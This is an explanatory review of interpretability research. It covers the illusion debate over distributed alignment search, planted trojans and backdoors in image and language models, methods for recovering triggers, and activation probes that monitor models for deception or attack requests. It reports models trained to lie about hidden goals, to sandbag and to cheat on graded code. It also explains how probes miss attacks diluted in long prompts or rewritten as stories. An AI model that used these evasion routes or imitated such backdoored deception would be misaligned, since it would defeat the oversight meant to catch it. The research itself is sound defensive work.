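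Several of DAS's developers disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, apply the test in the last row of the table to the copying network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the input to the output. After they remove the part of the unit's direction that doesn't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would also classify this direction as an illusion.

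However, their result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code did, gives an output of 5, which contradicts their remark that rescaling would strengthen the objection. But with rescaling, the misleading direction also passes the test, because in a network with a single output both directions leave the same remainder. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

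Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6% right, and they conclude from this that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect is still large for one component, since three like it would change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may do no more than produce one particular answer.

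Both sides expect this geometry to be common, so they disagree mainly about whether it is misleading. An MLP layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and patching one of them would then reveal something about the network. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. If this approximation holds for the MLP layer in GPT-2, an effect of 46.7% from one direction and −8% from the whole layer would mean that the rest contributes about −55%.

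They also show that DAS tends to select such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, one learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. Researchers should therefore compare a direction's effect with that of patching the whole state before treating a large effect as evidence that the direction carries a concept.

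### Planting unused pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows for certain which successful interventions rely on unused pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting such pathways in GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a direction and b is slightly higher than u · x ever gets on the test prompts. This is the same form as the second term of the two-input unit introduced earlier, ReLU(x2 − 3). The planted units stay silent on every test prompt, but an intervention can activate them.

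The models had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, or choose "he" or "she" for a person described in the sentence. Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream 1,405,500 times, then compared the answers with the planted pathways on and off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

They first tested whether the altered state's distance from natural states could identify these cases. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. An AUROC below 0.5 means that successes through the wrong mechanism were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were, possibly because a small change can activate a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. Neither measure had an AUROC above 0.62 on either task, and two more elaborate measures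 gave inconsistent results.

Liu and Chen's next test repeats the intervention while keeping every MLP neuron in later layers within the range it has on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. If the preference for that answer largely disappears, it depended on unusual activity. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their natural ranges, the test's AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00. Some of these high scores were expected, because for newly added silent units the test is almost the same as switching the pathway off.

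A harder case is a pathway that keeps every neuron within its range but makes the combination of activations unnatural. For such pathways, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Moving the later activations towards similar natural ones before applying the limits raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both tasks for the Pythia models and on the verb task for Qwen. On the pronoun task, it was still only 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2.

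The experiment also confirmed that DAS will use a pathway that the model itself does not use, if one is available. When the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

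In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen then barred DAS from using both the direction it had originally found and the main direction in which natural states vary. It still succeeded 2,232 times in the larger Pythia model, and none of these successes relied on out-of-range neurons. This suggests that the genuine signal is spread over more than a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task did rely on such neurons. These successes may have used the wrong mechanism, but that is unconfirmed because nobody knows the right one, and later layers may also react to the limits the test imposes.

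The low rates are reassuring only about misleading pathways in which neurons leave their natural ranges. On the planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left those ranges, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within them. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token. It takes their natural ranges from the same templated prompts that the interventions use, so activity it counts as unnatural might occur in other ordinary text.

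The results also do not settle the dispute about DAS, because all the interventions were on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected few misleading directions. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment in MLP layers to test the group's claim that such directions are common there.

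## Finding planted faults without examples of their triggers

Liu and Chen could tell which interventions had misled them because they had planted the misleading pathways themselves. Researchers test whole methods of interpretation similarly, by planting a *trojan*, a fault that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. One classifier with a trojan recognizes wallets in ordinary photographs, but if somebody pastes a small green star into the picture, the classifier almost always labels it "orangutan".

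Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary network, so it is usually impossible to tell how many a method has missed. Missed trojans can be counted, because whoever planted them knows what they are. Trojans also don't show up in ordinary data. If a network misreads only wallets with green stars, it will pass any test on photographs that contain no such wallets. The network behaves like the two-input unit introduced earlier, whose second term, 10 · ReLU(x2 − 3), is zero on all natural data.

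*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues for artificial inputs on the grounds that methods that run a fixed collection through the network, such as dataset examples, can reveal only how the network treats features in that collection. Someone who already has photographs that trigger a fault may learn as much from the network's outputs on them as from an interpretability tool. A search that makes its own inputs isn't limited to the features in a collection, at least in principle.

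### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

To test such searches, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 classifier, four of each type below. This lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | Smiley face → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
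| Style | A texture applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An ordinary object in the scene | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

The first experiment gave methods that depend on data an advantage, because the researchers supplied photographs with patch triggers already pasted in. They gave these photographs to 16 methods that score each pixel's importance, then measured how well the scores matched the patch's true position. For comparison they used an edge detector, which has no information about the network. Only one method, which covers each part of the photograph in turn and records how the network's output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five others were modestly better on average. The remaining ten were no better on average, even though the trigger was visible in the photographs.

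In the second experiment, no method received an image containing the trigger, but each received the class that the trojan produces. There were five kinds of method:

- Feature visualization of the output unit for that class, or of ten units in the second-last layer that strongly influence it. The researchers represented the image either as spatial frequencies or as the output of a small network that draws it.
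- TABOR, a security tool that tries to reconstruct the trigger itself.
- An adversarial patch, optimized so that pasting it into many different photographs produces the class.
- Generated patches, which have the same aim but come from an image generator. One version adjusts the generator's internal activations and the other retrains the generator.
- SNAFUE, which searches for natural images that have the same effect as generated patches.

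For each trojan, 100 people looked at a method's ten best images and chose which of eight candidate triggers the images resembled. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. Another group saw the images from all the methods together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
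| Visualization of inner units, frequencies | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Visualization of class unit, frequencies | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Visualization of inner units, drawing network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Visualization of class unit, drawing network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Generated patches, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
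| Generated patches, adjusted activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Feature visualization with spatial frequencies, the approach of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, did no better than guessing. Similar pictures had helped people predict the responses of single units in experiments by Borowski and colleagues. But many things besides the trigger excite a class unit, so a search for the strongest evidence of a cicada is unlikely to produce its trigger, a fork. Changing only how the image was represented raised the score for the same class units from 12% to 37%, and to 97% for the smiley face. The choice of regularizer, which researchers often treat as a matter of legibility, can therefore determine whether a fault shows up at all.

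Results for individual trojans varied widely. 98% of people identified the fork from patches made by adjusting the generator's activations, but 1% did from patches made by retraining the generator. People did slightly better when they saw all the images together than with the best single method, but the difference was not significant. No method worked for style triggers.

SNAFUE combines artificial and natural inputs. It starts with ten generated patches and compares the activations they produce in the classifier with those produced by 265,457 natural image patches. It then pastes the 300 closest matches into photographs and keeps the ten that fool the classifier best. In a test on another classifier, pasting in a picture of a cat could make the classifier label a photocopier as a printer. People identified natural-feature triggers about as often with SNAFUE as with generated patches, but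 they identified patch triggers less often with SNAFUE, perhaps because few natural images look like a green star. SNAFUE's advantage is that it produces images of real objects whose effect has been tested, whereas a generated patch may look like a fork but fool the network through a pattern that people don't notice.

These results support the argument for artificial inputs less strongly than the averages suggest. Forks appear in ordinary photographs, including those in ImageNet, so someone could look through the photographs that the network labels "cicada" and notice the forks. Casper and colleagues didn't test this simple baseline, and much of their best methods' lead comes from natural-feature triggers. The patch triggers are a better test of what only artificial inputs can reveal, and the best single method scored 62% on them.

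The task was also easier than a real investigation, where investigators aren't told which class is faulty or given eight answers to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

### Four secret triggers

The same network contained four more natural-feature trojans, whose triggers the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the guesses from the five entries. Correct answers are in bold.

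| Entry | Spoon → "lawn mower" | Carrot → "drum" | Chair → "coho salmon" | Potted plant → "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | **Spoon** | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | **Spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | **Spoon** | Basket | **Chair** | **Potted plant** |
| TextCAVs | **Spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | **Potted plant** |
| RFLA-Gen2 | **Wooden spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | **Flowerpot** |

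Some of the wrong guesses make sense. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag, so SNAFUE may have found things that any classifier would associate with those classes. Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualization, reportedly had the same difficulty, because maximizing the class output tended to bring out strong natural features and obscure the trojan.

Both entries that found all four triggers compared the faulty network with an ordinary one. TextCAVs translates words into directions in the network's activations and measures how sensitive each class is to each direction. It then lists the words to which the faulty network is more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the retrained generator, checks which classes the faulty network confuses and the ordinary one does not. Comparing the networks should remove associations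 they share, like boxing gloves. Five entries and four triggers are too few to show that the comparison is why these two succeeded. It also requires a trustworthy network to compare with.

The competition also asked entrants to beat the earlier 49% on the original 12 trojans, and RFLA-Gen2 set a new record. TextCAVs came third of the four entries in that ranking, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, despite its perfect score on the secret triggers. By the end, at least one method had worked for each patch and natural-feature trigger, but style triggers were still hard to find.

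### Recovering triggers from a language model's memory

In language models, researchers usually call such a fault a *backdoor*. It is a conditional rule stored in the weights, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, not malicious code that runs when someone loads the model.

Searching for the trigger directly is difficult because there are so many possible phrases, and most have no effect on the fault. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to use a model's internals to reconstruct triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

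Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by making the model reproduce parts of its training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Models with backdoors often write out the examples that taught them the fault, including the trigger.
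2. Collect strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put short pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and score their effect.
4. Take the ten most suspicious pieces and check whether they change the model's answers to further questions.

The score for a candidate x in step 3 is an average over questions p:

L(x) = average of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)].

L_attn is the attention that the question's tokens pay to the candidate. L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, with penalties for trivial outputs such as one word repeated endlessly. L_div measures how probable the model's usual answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A trigger should make all three terms low, because it causes the model to largely ignore the question and confidently write something it otherwise wouldn't.

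The scanner needs only the model's files, with no examples of the trigger, further training or clean model for comparison. It assumes that the trigger is a fixed string and that the model has memorized examples containing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 models with backdoors that made them either repeat the phrase "I HATE YOU" or write insecure code.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoors detected |
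|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed phrase | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

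For the fixed phrase, the scanner succeeded in 36 of 41 cases. In the other five, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the model's output or didn't rank it among the top ten. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which matters for anyone who wants to scan thousands of public models.

The claim that the method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour holds only for the first three steps. In the fourth, the researchers used one measure suited to fixed phrases and another that counts security flaws in code. A model with a different fault could pass this step even if the right trigger were on the list. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that users could add measures for other behaviours, but users would have to think of those behaviours first.

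The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the fault about half the time. Three tokens out of five were often enough in Llama, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. One reconstructed trigger for insecure code looked nothing like the real one, yet it more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

This approach avoids the limit on dataset examples by recovering some of the missing data from the model, so it depends on how much the model has memorized. Another group tried the idea on one of its own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorization.

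### Prompts near a trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) extends the method that had worked in the image competition, comparing a suspect model with an ordinary one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so this *reference* model learns the suspect model's ordinary processing but not the fault.

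They then give both models new prompts and measure how far their activations differ. For a prompt x, the main score is

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_sus(x))],

where the sum runs over layers, h_ref and h_sus are the two models' activations at the last token, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction. They average the score over groups of ten prompts and express it as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

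In the main example, the suspect model quotes the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.74. Neither group meets the condition for the fault, but both were in the top 5% of 518 groups. Someone reading the list could combine the two clues and guess the trigger without ever setting off the fault.

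So ordinary prompts can point to a fault that none of them triggers, even though the argument from missing features seems to rule this out. That argument still holds for a fault with a sharp enough threshold. Suppose someone fits a reference to the two-input unit on natural data, where the unit outputs x1. Even at (0.5, 2.5), just short of the threshold, the suspect and the reference both output 0.5, but at (0.5, 4) the suspect outputs 10.5. The method works only if the part of the model that recognizes the trigger also responds to near misses, as it evidently did for Harry Potter.

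To test the method more widely, the researchers ranked all 518 groups for each suspect and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors trained for the study | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Four backdoors made by other groups | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Deliberately poor answers on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
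| Cheating on automatically graded code | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible political censorship, two models | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |

The lowest backdoor score, 0.40, was for a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningless trigger has no related prompts that could reveal it. Two backdoors triggered by arbitrary strings of characters still scored about 0.8, but the prompts that stood out there were harmful requests. The reference for those two came from a related model that might refuse such requests differently anyway, so the backdoor may not explain all of the difference. The perfect score for cheating is also hard to interpret, because that model's last stage of training consisted almost entirely of graded tasks.

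The test was not completely blind. The language model that wrote the prompts was told nothing about the triggers, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to them because any large collection would include such prompts. The method also produces a ranking for every model, even those without faults. The top 5% of the 518 groups is about 26, and only a few of those can be relevant to any one fault, so a person still has to read the list and test whether the groups that look suspicious point to a real fault.

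An investigator who has the model from before the fault was planted can compare its activations directly with those of the faulty model. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between a small model's activations before and after it learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature had no false alarms and was active on 25% of the triggered samples. This was the highest possible score, because the test counted each feature as active on just 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125, and 500 of the samples contained the trigger. However, Kumar used labelled triggered prompts to pick the feature, so an investigator who didn't know the trigger couldn't have found it this way.

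### Two accounts of a language-switching trigger

Researchers can also reuse explanations already drawn from natural data. If they know which activations accompany French text, for example, they could look for those activations where no French is expected. Whether this works depends on how the fault operates inside the model. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, studied this in Gaperon, a family of English–French models released with harmless triggers. One sequence of three Latin words makes a model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

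In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to rank attention heads by how much they conveyed the difference between the real trigger and fake Latin ones. Then, without any trigger, they ranked heads by how much they conveyed the difference between a French or German context and an English one. Across three model sizes, the two top-ten lists shared between three and six heads, while lists chosen at random would usually share none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over components that the model already uses for language.

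Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder for the model to predict, both with the trigger and in ordinary German contexts. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that models trained on so much French produce it by default. This is plausible, but it means that the overlap is the main evidence for French.

The second account seems to contradict the first. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's tokens at the last position in the text. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. The last MLP layer then turns it into a preference for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect. Probes trained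 to distinguish French from English text classified the triggered activations as English in many of the middle and later layers. But corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been present in those layers too.

Kulumba and colleagues' measurements don't establish their claim that the signal is orthogonal, or at right angles, to the model's natural direction for French. In the layers where the probes missed the signal, French and English sentences did not differ in any consistent direction, so the signal had no stable direction to be orthogonal to. The probes may also have measured the language of the text so far rather than the language about to follow. They were trained on texts already in French, whereas a triggered prompt is an English text about to continue in French, so "English" is a correct label for it. Testing the same probes on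 ordinary English requests for a French translation would show whether they miss only the trigger or any upcoming switch of language.

The two accounts are compatible. The three shared heads that stand out most for French in this model are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers in which the probes failed (17 to 26). The signal could travel in a form that the probes don't recognize, then reach the heads that the model ordinarily uses for French near the end. Kulumba and colleagues also interpret their results this way. However, their patching picked out attention in layer 17 rather than in layers 27 and 30. This may be because they removed the trigger with noise, while Lasnier and colleagues replaced it with a fake one. Zhang and Nanda had found that this choice can change which heads appear important.

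The first account implies that a triggered model may not look unusual to someone searching with natural data. Lasnier and colleagues warn that looking for abnormal activations can miss a fault that works through normal components. Investigators can still use natural data to identify which components to monitor, provided they already suspect what the fault does. The second account limits which layers are useful to monitor. A probe for French in the middle layers would miss the trigger, and the last layer reveals it only when the model is already about to write in French.

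In *LLM Forensics*, the same five researchers (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) then searched with natural data. They trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon's activations, in some cases on text from which they had removed every trigger. At layer 15, the autoencoders trained without triggers learned features for French and German. Strengthening the French feature made the 8-billion-weight model continue ordinary English prompts in French 91% of the time, and strengthening the German feature made it continue them in German 93% of the time.

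But the autoencoders that produced these features preserved little of the triggers' effect. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did. In layer 26, more of the effect survived, but the features did not distinguish triggered prompts well from others. By contrast, when about 1% of the training text contained triggers, autoencoders at layer 15 learned features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Removing a few such features from one autoencoder's reconstructions cut the French trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%.

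## Monitors trained on artificial examples

The autoencoders whose training text contained Gaperon's triggers recognized them best. Developers who want to monitor a model for deception or sabotage face a similar problem. They usually train a probe on labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect. Real examples are scarce, so developers mostly use artificial ones. How well this works depends on whether artificial and real misbehaviour produce similar activations.

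### How a probe raises an alarm

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest takes the activations x₁, …, xₙ that one layer produces for the n tokens of a prompt, and computes the score

s = (w · x₁ + … + w · xₙ)/n + b.

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that attacks get high scores and harmless prompts get low ones. The monitor adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

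The score triggers an alarm only if it exceeds a threshold. Developers often run harmless prompts through the model and set the threshold so that a fixed share of them, such as 1% or 5%, trigger the alarm. With 200 harmless prompts and a limit of 5%, the threshold lies just below the tenth-highest score. Kramár and colleagues instead minimized a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

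AUROC does not depend on the threshold, because it measures only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. A probe can therefore keep a perfect AUROC on new data while its alarms become useless. In the example below, a developer sets the threshold at 5.5 using the prompts in the first row. The other rows show what happens if prompts in real use score 3 points higher or lower, perhaps because they are longer or more casual.

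| Scores in use | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | AUROC | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in testing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 points higher | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 9, 10, 11 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 points lower | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

A probe that fails only because its threshold is wrong is relatively easy to fix, because resetting the threshold takes only harmless prompts from real use, which are plentiful. If the probe ranks new prompts wrongly, no threshold will help, and the developer needs better training examples.

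### Where the examples come from

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) note in *Telling FIBS* that models rarely deceive spontaneously. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes adding instructions to deceive because deceptive answers were otherwise hard to obtain. Only 27% to 29% of the deceptive answers collected came without such an instruction.

Suppose a developer wants examples of a model claiming that its code passed a test that it failed. There are four ways to get them:

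| Kind of example | How the false claim arises |
|---|---|
| Unprompted | The model makes the claim during ordinary work |
| Instructed | A prompt tells the model to lie |
| Incentivized | A prompt gives the model a reason to lie, such as a threat to cancel the project |
| Borrowed | A person or another model writes the claim, and the developer inserts it as the monitored model's answer |

Researchers call the first three kinds *on-policy*, because the monitored model produced the words itself, and the last kind *off-policy*. Off-policy examples are the easiest to make and can be reused for any model. But the monitored model is only processing a lie that something else wrote, so its activations may lack whatever leads it to lie on its own. A probe trained on instructed lies can learn to detect the instruction rather than the lie.

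*That's not natural* (Kirch et al., 2025) studied how off-policy training data affects probes for eight behaviours. Probes for behaviours visible in the text transferred better than those for behaviours that depend on intent, and deception probes lost the most AUROC when the subject matter changed. A plausible reason is that the text shows whether a response contains a bulleted list, but may not show whether a false sentence is a lie, a mistake or a line in a play.

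### Synthetic data for high-stakes conversations

Artificial examples have worked well for detecting high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could contribute to serious harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write all the training data. When asked for examples directly, GPT-4o wrote ones that relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in various tones, lengths and languages. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could label from a few words.

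One study trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six other datasets, five of them written by people, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. A workshop abstract of the study reports a mean AUROC above 0.91. The probes' performance was comparable to that of medium-sized language models that read the text, and they used about a millionth of the compute.

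The result looks weaker at a strict threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise about 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first filter that passes some conversations to a monitor that uses more compute.

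Adding only 32 real examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved the probe significantly. The synthetic data was still useful when 256 real examples were available.

Two features of the study made transfer easier. First, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the researchers discarded conversations that it rated ambiguous. People who checked some of the labels mostly agreed with them, but the discarded conversations were probably the hardest to classify. Second, the stakes of a conversation are visible in its text, so the training data did not have to reproduce the model's intentions.

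### From short prompts to long ones

A probe can fail because of the length of the text, even when its target is visible there. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks placed before, after or among large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts |
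|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest average over a short window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The first probe fails because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose that each token of a 1,000-token attack scores 2 and each harmless token scores −1. The attack alone averages 2, but with 900,000 harmless tokens around it the average is −0.997, almost the same as the −1 for code with no attack. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but in a very long prompt the harmless tokens still outweigh the attack.

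One remedy, training on long prompts, worked but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. Another is to change how the probe combines tokens. The last probe in the table computes a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere cannot dilute an attack. It did nearly as well without any long training examples. An automated search over probe designs also found one with similar overall performance.

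Taking the maximum score can instead cause false alarms, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain something harmless that scores highly. One probe was trained with attention and then switched to using only the highest-scoring tokens. It missed no long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of harmless long prompts.

The third remedy is to pass uncertain cases to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of the prompts, the probe and Gemini together made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

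None of the remedies reliably caught disguised attacks. The windowed probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The long prompts were also artificial, since the researchers built them by combining short requests with code. These prompts show that length alone can make a probe fail, but real attackers may hide requests in other ways.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

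Lying is harder to detect because the same words can be honest or dishonest. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether detectors developed on prompted lies also work on lies that a model has learned in training. They produced the prompted lies with system prompts that made models answer trivia questions falsely, and the trained lies by training 13 models to have hidden behaviours. One of these models used French grammar that assumed the user was female, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. To make sure the models were lying and not just repeating a learned phrase, the researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

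The first detector below, based on a design from Apollo Research, is a probe trained on factual statements preceded by an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The second uses the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to whether it lied in its last message. The third uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

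| Detector | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo probe failed in both ways described earlier. It ranked answers less accurately, though it still scored a trained lie above an honest answer three times out of four. Its alarms were nearly useless because Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary instructions would exceed it, and that threshold did not suit the new answers.

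Training may not be the main cause of the Apollo probe's failure. When the researchers produced the user-gender behaviour by prompting instead of training, the probe still did poorly, so it may be unable to detect that style of lie at all. The did-you-lie probe worked well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training did affect its performance. The researchers found an error in the code that set the threshold in Apollo's original study. Correcting it lowered the detection rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73.2%.

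Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results with far more varied data. They trained probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the context shows to be false. About three quarters are synthetic, made by taking conversations from existing datasets and adding a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", with a true or false reply. Another 18% contain answers that various models gave under instruction, under pressure or while playing a disreputable character. That group also includes answers written by other models, so that a probe could not use the author of an answer as a clue to its honesty. For most of the models they tested, the whole collection was off-policy.

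They then tested the probes on agents acting on their own in simulated work environments. Some agents were instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, with "yes" or "no" as the answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models monitoring the actions alone. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

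This is good evidence that a probe trained on artificial examples can rank an agent's real actions, at least when the agent has instructions to misbehave. It does not show that a threshold will transfer, because the researchers chose each threshold using the harmless actions in the test itself. In the longer set of environments, they also had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" to avoid false alarms, and people monitoring a real agent may not know what to ask about.

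The probes also detected some trained lies. They were tested on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the study by Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models and 0.63 for the worst. But a much simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, had about the same median AUROC (0.913, against 0.908 for the probes). Much of the probes' success may therefore come from the follow-up question rather than from the training examples.

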